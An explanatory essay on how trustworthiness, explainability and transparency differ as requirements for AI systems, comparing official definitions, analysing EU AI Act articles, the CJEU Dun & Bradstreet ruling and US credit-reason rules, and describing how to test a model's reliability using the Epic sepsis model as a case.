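# Trustworthy, explainable and transparent AI: three distinct requirements and how organisations confuse them

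## What trustworthiness, explainability and transparency each ask for

Laws, technical standards and company policies require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be trustworthy, explainable and transparent. An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The three requirements differ, and an organisation needs different evidence to meet each, but the words usually appear together and many documents treat one as part of another.

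Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. A loan officer must decide how much to rely on the scores, which is a question of trustworthiness. A system and the people who run it are trustworthy when there is good evidence that the system does what others rely on it to do, within stated limits. The bank would answer the officer with a record of how often the scores proved right, for which kinds of applicant, and when nobody should use them. An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know why, which is a question of explainability. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a given person can use, why a system produced an output or a pattern of outputs. Transparency means making information about the system and its effects available to those who need it, who may include applicants, staff and regulators. The bank would start by telling them that a model does the scoring.

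The bank can answer one of these questions well and leave the others open. The rejected applicant can't learn why she was rejected from a thorough public description of the model, and the regulator can't work out the error rate from a clear explanation of her rejection. Substitution means offering evidence for one of the three requirements as if it met another. Organisations that use the three terms loosely can easily do this without noticing.

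### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude of relying on a system, and it may not match the system's trustworthiness. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as something users grant. Trust involves uncertainty and is limited to a context. A doctor may trust a decision-support tool for medical advice but have no reason to trust it for legal advice. Users who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may misuse it, and those who underestimate it may fail to use a helpful tool. Duenser and Douglas call trust "calibrated" or "warranted" when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Calibration also has a narrower statistical meaning, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The desired behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it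 is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, develop AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee's working page of definitions, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, defines trust as the "degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence" that a product or system will behave as intended, and trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A survey can show that most customers trust a bank's model, but showing that the model is trustworthy requires testing it.

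Duenser and Douglas argue that trust in technology has two parts, reliance on the product and trust in its supplier. They are replying to writers who object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone. The provider (the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its name) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its work) can deserve different degrees of trust. A user may also depend on a product while distrusting its maker, perhaps because she has confidence in the regulations that apply to it or because her employer leaves her no choice. Evidence of trustworthiness therefore has to cover people and procedures as well as software.

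Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics and found that many did not distinguish trust from trustworthiness. They found that 108 papers discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, but only 23 connected it with reliability and safety, the principle that bears most directly on whether a system deserves trust. Researchers usually assumed that explaining a system builds trust in it, but offered little clear evidence for this. The sample came from a wider review of design patterns for responsible AI, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

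### What there is to explain, and what there is to disclose

Explaining one output and explaining a whole model are separate tasks. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, an ISO/IEC report on software testing uses "explainability" for understanding how a system came up with a given result and "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works. Other documents do not keep to those labels, but the distinction still matters. Suppose the bank publishes a list of the factors that weigh most across all applications. The list may not help a rejected applicant understand her result, because the decision depended on a factor that rarely counts. Conversely, software that looks for cancer cells might highlight the part of an image that led to its finding. A doctor can use that for the patient at hand and still learn nothing about how the model behaves on images from a different scanner.

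Transparency divides in a similar way, between information about a system and information about an organisation, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has an entry for each. A system is transparent when "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". The notes to the entry give examples such as performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and data labelling procedures. An organisation is transparent when it communicates its appropriate activities and decisions to those stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. For the bank, the model's error rate is information about the system, while who decided to buy the model and whether a loan officer may overrule it are information about the organisation. The provider will often hold the first kind and the deployer the second, so a deployer that passes on its supplier's documentation may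 have disclosed nothing about itself. Both entries include a warning that disclosing the wrong information can violate security, privacy or confidentiality.

### Four sets of official definitions

An organisation looking for an official definition will soon find four. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually cited by its number, 22989. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines its terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains principles that governments agreed on and revised in 2024, and the OECD adds a rationale in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. The fourth set comes from an expert group that advised the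 European Commission. The Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* covers the group's 2019 guidelines and the self-assessment checklist the group derived from them in 2020.

| | Trustworthiness | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a way that others can verify | Ability of a system to express the important factors behind its results so that people understand them | Appropriate information about the system reaches relevant stakeholders; a second entry covers the organisation |
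| NIST | Seven characteristics, with "valid and reliable" as the base | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates | The extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs |
| OECD | Five principles that belong together | People affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it | Disclosure that AI is in use, and information about how it works and where it falls short |
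| EU expert group | Lawful, ethical and robust AI, with seven requirements | An explanation of the decision process that suits the recipient's expertise, and reasons for deploying the system | Openness about data, system and business model, including traceability, explainability and communication |

ISO/IEC and NIST use different terms for explaining why a system made a decision. ISO/IEC calls this explainability, and notes that the explanation need not argue that the system chose the best course. In NIST's terms, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. If a buyer writes "explainability" into a contract to get reasons for individual decisions, the ISO/IEC definition roughly covers that, but a supplier could meet NIST's definition by describing only the model's mechanism.

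The definitions also change over time and vary by domain. In NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), transparency meant that a system's output was sufficient for evaluating compliance. NIST adopted a much broader definition two years later and is now revising the framework again. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) keeps several definitions of some characteristics for different domains. A policy or contract that uses any of these words should name the document and edition.

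Under the OECD's Principle 1.3, organisations should tell people what an AI system can and cannot do, when they are dealing with AI, what factors or logic led to an output, and what they need to know to challenge a harmful output. Context and the state of the art limit all four, but only the third, the explanation, is also qualified by "where feasible and useful". The OECD's rationale is that explainability may reduce accuracy, privacy or security for some systems, and that the expense may fall hardest on small firms. An organisation can therefore follow the principle on "transparency and explainability" without explaining an output if it judges the explanation infeasible.

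Even careful texts shift from discussing trustworthiness to discussing trust. In a chapter about what makes AI systems trustworthy, NIST writes that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system", but greater confidence helps only when the system merits it.

### Terms inside other terms

The EU expert group treats explainability as one part of transparency, and transparency as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The other requirements include technical robustness, privacy, fairness and accountability. The other parts of transparency are traceability (keeping records of how a system and its outputs came about) and communication. According to PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page that quotes the group's guidelines, transparency covers "the data, the system and the business models". The group also defines explainability broadly. According to a companion PANELFIT page, explainability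 includes how far a system shapes an organisation's decisions and why the organisation deployed it. A bank could therefore answer a rejected applicant's request for an explanation by saying why it automated its lending, and cite the guidelines to support calling that an explanation.

The other three bodies group the terms differently. The ISO/IEC standard has separate clauses for explainability and transparency, among others, under trustworthiness. Its open-ended list of example trustworthiness characteristics includes transparency but not explainability. NIST pairs transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability. It calls transparency, explainability and interpretability "distinct characteristics that support each other". The OECD puts transparency and explainability into one principle, and in 2024 it moved the text on traceability to the principle on accountability.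 A log of model versions is therefore evidence of transparency under the EU group's scheme, but of accountability under the OECD's.

Treating explainability as part of transparency, and transparency as part of trustworthiness, makes claims about AI systems harder to check. An organisation that buys an explanation tool can then claim progress on all three, even though the tool doesn't measure how often the system is wrong.

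### Seven documents compared

*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven such documents. Two are the EU expert group's guidelines and ISO/IEC 22989. The others are the EU AI Act, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems (a different text from the Recommendation), a German specification for describing the trustworthiness of AI products (VDE SPEC 90012), a guideline from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethics in the design of any kind of system.

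The team drew up 24 criteria, each a question that begins "Does the document distinctly…". One covers whether the document defines transparency or a closely related concept. Three cover stages in a system's life, from design to retirement. Eleven concern the kind of information, such as the model, the training data, the reasons for particular outputs, known failure modes, foreseeable consequences and the operator's business interests. The criterion on business interests would apply, for example, to a health-advice app whose maker's real aim is to get data for building a prediction model for insurers. The remaining nine concern audiences. They cover whether transparency should vary with the recipient, and whether the document names users, affected people who are not users, operators, auditors, regulators, developers, or companies that build further products on the system.

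Each answer was "yes", "no" or "unclear". A document received a "yes" if it clearly adopted the idea, either explicitly or by plain implication, and a "no" if it made no reference to it. "Unclear" meant that the text might support the idea implicitly. At least two authors analysed each document. When they disagreed, a group of at least five decided, and if the group could not fully agree on an item, it was marked "unclear".

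All seven documents call for transparency, but the OECD framework, the VDE specification and the Fraunhofer guideline leave its definition unclear or give none. Six include the explanation of outputs, with IEEE 7000 as the exception. All seven hold that information must suit its audience, and all include end users. After that the agreement thins out:

- Four documents name testing or auditing organisations as an audience, and only the AI Act and the VDE specification give regulators dedicated treatment.
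- Only the AI Act deals explicitly with the case in which one company supplies a general-purpose model and another builds a product on it.
- ISO/IEC 22989 has no requirement to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and does not name affected non-users as an audience.
- ISO/IEC 22989 alone makes transparency at a system's retirement explicit, and it offers no concrete measures for that stage.

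The team concluded that no two documents share a completely compatible conception of transparency. The results on audiences matter most in practice. The criterion is whether a document names affected people as an audience for transparency in particular. ISO/IEC 22989 does not meet it, although the standard's list of stakeholder roles includes an "AI subject". On this strict reading, a supplier that promises transparency "in line with ISO/IEC 22989" has promised nothing to the job applicants its software ranks.

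Genovesi and colleagues call their work a pilot, and the ratings depend on interpretation. Most of the documents date from 2019 to 2022, before large language models were in wide use, which accounts for some of the differences. The method also biases the score for defining transparency upwards, because a document could pass the first criterion by defining "explainability" or "traceability" in a sense close to transparency. The comparison therefore starts from the assumption that transparency is the broader concept and explainability is part of it.

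### Broad terms or narrow ones

Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, make a good case for treating transparency as a wider concept than explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops methods for explaining models. Programmers seldom write discrimination into an algorithm on purpose. It tends to emerge from the way the learning process and the data interact, so a review of the code is unlikely to find it. Larsson and Heintz cite a report on "algorithmic transparency" that listed seven things to address, only one of which was algorithms. The others were data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. They also raise issues that an organisation concerned only with explainability would miss, because no method of explaining a model would bring them up: trade secrets, the danger that people will game a system once they know its rules, the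 obscure trade in consumer data, and personalised results that keep a supervisory agency from seeing the overall pattern.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* similarly defines transparent AI to include knowing how and why a model behaved as it did in a specific context. NIST also argues for a broad view of trustworthiness, because its characteristics trade off against one another. An organisation that addresses them one at a time can cover them all and still have an untrustworthy system. Proving one characteristic also depends on others, since it is difficult to establish that an opaque system is accurate or fair, and harder still as the system changes.

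The argument for separate terms is that a broad one obscures which requirements a system must meet and which it has met. Duenser and Douglas take up Reinhardt's complaint that AI ethics has overloaded "trust" until it is a buzzword for whatever people consider good. They ask whether, if trustworthiness contains every principle, a system must satisfy all of them before anyone should trust it, or only some, and which ones. The broad definition doesn't settle this. Genovesi and colleagues, who use a broad concept themselves, observe that an organisation can separately tell users about the AI, explain its workings to auditors and give access to information about the model. Each counts as transparency, so the organisation can do only the cheapest and report it as progress on transparency. Larsson and Heintz concede that the word makes whoever uses it look good, through its associations with light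 and knowledge, and that organisations can disclose information strategically in order to obscure.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different jobs in mind. Broad terms suit someone listing things to consider, but someone checking whether an organisation has met a requirement needs narrow ones, because a check is worth little unless the organisation can fail it. Transparency can cover many audiences and many kinds of information without including explainability. Some recent guidance treats explainability separately. ISO/IEC (2025) published a specification on it, TS 6254, and Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), a guideline from the German digital industry association, has a chapter on explainability next to one on fairness.

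When the three terms are defined narrowly, no requirement implies another, and all six of the following cases can occur. Under the EU group's nested scheme, a system that lacks explainability falls short of transparency by definition, and one that lacks transparency falls short of trustworthiness. Three of the cases (the tumour detector, the fraud filter and the insurer) therefore could not occur under that scheme.

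- A tumour detector is trustworthy but not explainable if it performs well in repeated trials at the hospitals that use it and nobody can say why it flagged a particular scan.
- A bank's fraud filter is trustworthy but not transparent if outside auditors confirm its accuracy in private and customers never learn that software screens their payments.
- A one-page points table for loans can be perfectly explainable and still untrustworthy, because its forecasts of who will repay are hardly better than chance.
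- Engineers at a recruitment firm may be able to account for every ranking their software produces, which makes it explainable, while the firm keeps its use secret from applicants.
- A city that publishes its model's purpose, data and dreadful error rates is transparent about a system that nobody should rely on.
- An insurer may publish test results, known faults and complaint figures for its pricing model, and so be transparent, yet have no way to tell a customer why her premium went up.

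## Finding out which requirement a law sets

The heading of a legal provision is a poor guide to the evidence it calls for. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act has the heading "Transparency and provision of information to deployers", yet much of what it makes providers hand over is evidence about how accurate and robust a system is. A contract that asks for "transparent and trustworthy AI" is worse, because nobody can check whether the supplier has delivered it. Four questions usually settle what a demand amounts to:

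1. Who receives the information?
2. What is it about: one decision, the system, or the organisation that runs it?
3. When is it due: before purchase, at first contact, after a decision, or only on request?
4. What must the recipient be able to do with it?

Which requirement a law sets generally depends on what the person receiving the information needs to do with it. Someone judging how far to rely on a system needs evidence that it is trustworthy, and someone correcting or contesting a result needs an explanation. If she only needs to know a fact, such as that a machine is answering her, the law requires only transparency. The evidence must also reach the right person, concern the right thing and arrive in time. One provision can set several requirements, each of which needs its own evidence.

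Suppose a city buys software that ranks applications for social housing, and the draft contract obliges the supplier to "ensure that the system is transparent". The supplier could satisfy that clause by publishing a brochure. Using the four questions, the city could instead require the supplier to give caseworkers the error rates for each type of household before the system goes live, in a form that lets them decide which rankings to check by hand. A separate clause could entitle each rejected applicant to learn, within two weeks, which factors moved her down the list, so that she can correct a wrong entry. The first clause requires evidence of trustworthiness and the second requires an explanation, and neither needs the word "transparent".

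Sometimes a legal text doesn't answer one of the questions, most often the last. Whoever must provide the information will then probably choose the least demanding interpretation.

### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, weeks before the general start date, the European Parliament and Council amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They said that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

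The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. One group of high-risk systems covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The other covers AI that works as a safety component of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the rest of the timetable is largely unchanged.

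| Provision | Applies from | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly; those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Article 50: telling people about AI and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | For generative systems already on the market, the duty to mark output began on 2 December 2026 |
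| Article 53: documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | None stated, but the right depends on rules that the EU has postponed |

The exemption for older high-risk systems also covers some units sold after the deadline. Under the amendment's recitals, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design remains unchanged. A recruiter could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 13. Buyers should ask when the provider first sold the system and what it has changed since.

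Many summaries are out of date. A European Commission FAQ written before the amendment still gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III. It also describes a proposal to make that date depend on when the standards were ready, but the legislators adopted fixed dates.

### Article 13: instructions for the deployer

Article 13 governs what the provider must tell the deployer. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, instructions for use must accompany every high-risk system, so they are due when the deployer receives it. The deployer must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". That is mostly a question of reliance, and the required contents fit it. They include:

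- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower these;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- the arrangements for human oversight.

The items in the list come without conditions, but the provider must give figures on particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and describe any features that help to explain the output only "where applicable". A provider whose CV-ranking model has no such features could argue that the second duty doesn't apply, although it must still enable the deployer to interpret the rankings. A buyer who needs error rates by sex and age, or reasons for individual rankings, should put both into the contract. Until the end of 2027, the contract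 is the buyer's only way to secure any of the information Article 13 will require, unless another law requires it.

The job applicant receives nothing under Article 13. If a recruiter answers her question about a rejection by saying that its software "meets the AI Act's transparency requirements", it is referring to a document that describes the system in general and was written for someone else. Asking who receives the information is enough to detect this substitution.

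### Article 50: telling people that they face AI

Article 50 requires transparency in the narrow sense. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the article's several duties, which have different recipients. The provider of a chatbot must design it to tell people at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. A deployer that uses emotion recognition or sorts people by biometric traits must tell those exposed to the system that it is operating. Deployers must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

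The marks and the labels show why the recipient matters. A mark inside a file is for detection software, while a label is for people, who must be able to perceive it without special tools. A company that publishes a deepfake of a politician therefore has to tell viewers that the video is a deepfake, at the latest when they first see it, even if the provider has embedded a mark.

Published text needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check does not count as review. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the duties began, cover the scope of these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

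The recipient cannot learn from any of this whether the output is good or why the system produced it. The Commission writes that the notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". A notice can prompt people to be careful, but to calibrate their trust they need some idea of how often the system is wrong, and Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose an error rate. The notice about emotion recognition need not even include the purpose. An organisation can comply fully with Article 50 while its chatbot gives customers false answers every day.

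### Article 53: three audiences for one model

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is one that other companies can build into many different products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the documents that the model's provider must produce, which differ by audience.

The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the technical documentation, which covers training, testing and evaluation results. Companies that plan to build the model into their own systems must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, and the summary helps rights holders start finding out whether their work was in the training data.

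Providers give evaluation results, the evidence that bears most directly on trustworthiness, to authorities on request and under confidentiality rules. The published training summary describes what went into a model and does not prove that the model is reliable. A model can have a complete summary and still perform poorly at the buyer's task. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on the model should ask for the documentation meant for companies that build on such models, and should also test the assistant.

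Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to draw up the documentation for authorities or other companies if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on its usage. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Anyone can inspect an exempt model, which is a form of transparency, but a company building on it may have to work out the model's limitations itself.

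The Article 53 duties took effect in August 2025. According to Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners, the Commission and the AI Office have had stronger powers to supervise and enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### Article 86: explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure,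 and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

The four questions reveal two gaps in Article 86. It sets no deadline for the answer, and it does not state what the person must be able to do with the explanation. On the second point, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible reading, since an explanation nobody can act on is hardly "meaningful", but it is an interpretation. A deployer might prefer to say only that a model contributed a score and that income was the main element. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), commissioned by Austria's social ministry, offers businesses guidance on how to respond to requests for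 an explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, which includes every such system in use today. They are exempt from the whole Regulation, apart from the prohibited practices, until their design changes significantly. An applicant can reply that the legislators chose in detail what to postpone and did not include Article 86. Courts will have to decide, but the text seems to favour a deployer who argues that the right does not apply yet, and data protection law is the better place to start for a person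 who wants reasons now.

She may have to do so later as well. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides it for fully automated decisions. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect. The new right adds most where a human decides after seeing a system's score, because the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions may not cover that case.

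### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading judgment on the GDPR's version of the right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least by not adequately justifying its inability to do so. A dispute followed over what the company had to do to comply, and the Vienna administrative court referred the question to the CJEU, which gave judgment almost three years later.

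The phone company made the refusal, but the company that produced the score had the duty to explain. This built on a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how, and can understand and challenge the decision. This answers the question that Article 86 leaves open. The company therefore cannot meet the requirement with a general account of how credit scoring works, or with an explanation of her case that does not match the calculation.

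Handing over the algorithm fails this test, because the court held that merely communicating it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. To use a scoring formula, the customer would need the values the company had entered for her, the pass threshold and the skill to run the calculation, and she might still not see which value had led to her rejection. An auditor could make good use of the same formula. The company would have disclosed how its scoring works without explaining the decision to the customer, which makes this a clear judicial example of transparency used in place of explainability.

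The court suggested that the company could give the customer a counterfactual, telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. She might learn, for example, that three more years at her current address would have been enough. This explanation is concise and specific to her case, and it lets her spot an error if the company has her address history wrong. But if the company had also used her age, a counterfactual about her address would not reveal that, and the court requires an account of which data the company used. A counterfactual therefore works best as part of the answer, and a company that sends nothing else risks not meeting the requirement. Other forms of explanation may also be acceptable, since the court said only that a counterfactual "could" be appropriate.

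Companies often object that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that does so must give the information it claims is protected to the supervisory authority or the court. That body, not the company, weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see, which may be only part of the material. National law cannot make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. When a company refuses an explanation citing secrecy, a checker can ask whether it has submitted the information to the authority or the court.

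### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for decades, under a law that is much more specific and in some ways requires less. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying only that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards is not enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually based its decision on, and the rule's official commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

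The recipient, the subject and the deadline are clear, and the duty applies whether a person or a machine decided. The lender has to give less detail than in Europe. According to the commentary, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". That notice would probably not satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires a company to explain how it used the data. But an American applicant gets reasons within weeks and without a lawsuit, while the Austrian customer was still waiting for hers years later.

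A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender bases the refusal on a credit report. The lender must then name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. The Act is more direct than many AI laws about what she should be able to do with the information.

Both duties come from statutes and remain in force, but the status of the official guidance on how they apply to AI is less certain. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender can't use its model's complexity to excuse missing or vague reasons, and can't just pick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. In May 2025 the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents as part of a general retreat from guidance. A lender or auditor should therefore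 check whether a circular is still in effect before citing it, and base the argument on the statute and the rule. In November 2025 the agency also proposed to narrow Regulation B, chiefly by removing liability for neutral policies that disproportionately harm protected groups, but the proposal did not target the duty to give reasons.

### Is an acceptable risk enough to make AI trustworthy?

None of the four articles requires anyone to show that a system is "trustworthy", but the European Commission often uses the word when describing the Act. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission says the rules aim to foster trustworthy AI and that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". In the older FAQ, it says high-risk systems must meet requirements that make them "safe and trustworthy".

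Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of a system's risks. In their reading, the EU wanted people to take up AI and believed they would do so only if they trusted it. Its law sorts systems by risk, bans some, sets conditions for others and leaves the rest alone, and it treats whatever passes as trustworthy. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU had a simplistic idea of trust and was overstating what its law could do. People might still distrust systems that deserve trust, or trust systems that don't.

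Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk is judged acceptable, and the provider usually makes that judgement itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. A risk can also be acceptable because little is at stake. A film recommender that is wrong most of the time poses hardly any risk, but nobody should rely on it. According to the European Commission's older FAQ, the Commission estimated while preparing the proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The risks of those systems may well be acceptable, but the Act requires no evidence that they work.

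A defender of the Act can answer that "trustworthy" describes its purpose and is not a label it awards. No authority certifies a system as trustworthy. A legislature can't command trust, but it can require evidence of trustworthiness by making providers test their systems, state the accuracy users can expect, and disclose the conditions under which performance drops. Risk and reliability also overlap where the stakes are high, since an inaccurate credit model endangers applicants' rights by misjudging them. The critique first appeared in 2023 and addressed the Commission's proposal, and the right to an explanation was added in the final Act.

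This reply holds for the high-risk rules, if providers follow them in earnest. It does not support the broader claim that the Act ensures people can trust AI, because that claim also covers many systems whose providers don't have to produce any evidence. It also doesn't apply to systems that the law exempts because of when they first went on sale. Two CV-ranking tools with the same error rate can differ in legal status only because one first went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

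Anyone who reads that a system is "compliant with the AI Act" should ask which articles the provider means and whether they apply to the system yet. A provider selling a recruitment tool in December 2026 can truthfully make this claim without having measured the tool's accuracy, because the rule requiring providers to report accuracy does not apply to such tools for another year.

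## Gathering evidence that a system deserves trust

A provider can measure how often its recruitment tool is right even if no law requires it yet. The procedure is much the same for a CV-ranking tool, a credit score or a hospital alarm, and a buyer can carry out most of it without seeing inside the system.

### From a claim to a repeated test

The first step is to write down what the system will be used for and the claim to be tested. "The alarm is accurate" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what the alarm should catch, in which patients and how early. A hospital could test this instead: "On our general wards, the alarm catches at least 60% of sepsis cases before they develop, and at least one alarm in four is right." The hospital should also list the patients and settings the claim doesn't cover, such as children or intensive care.

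The next step is to test the system on recent cases from the organisation that will use it, excluding any the developer used for training. This is necessary because a model learns patterns that depend on the practices of the hospitals or banks that supplied its training data, such as which blood tests staff order and when, and those practices differ elsewhere. The tester also has to decide what counts as a right answer. The case definition and the share of patients who have the condition strongly influence the measured performance, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, an overview of AI in sepsis care.

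Developers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. To check calibration, the tester groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's predicted risk with the share who developed sepsis. Among patients given a risk of about 20%, about one in five should have developed it.

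Calibration matters because the hospital has to choose a threshold above which the alarm goes off, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be a patient's probability of sepsis, *M* the harm from missing a case and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the model overstates every risk by a factor of two, patients with a stated risk of 10% have a real risk of 5%, and the alarm goes off for some patients whose real risk is below the threshold.

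Someone then has to count the errors at that threshold and estimate the harm they do. In sepsis, a missed case can be fatal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time and makes staff a little more likely to ignore the next one. The totals can also hide much worse performance for one group of patients, so errors need to be checked separately by group.

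Finally, someone independent of the developer should repeat the test, because the developer chooses the data, the definition of a right answer and the threshold, and can make favourable choices without intending to mislead.

### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They did not need access to the model's workings to do this.

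Their sample covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the count follows by subtraction:

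| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

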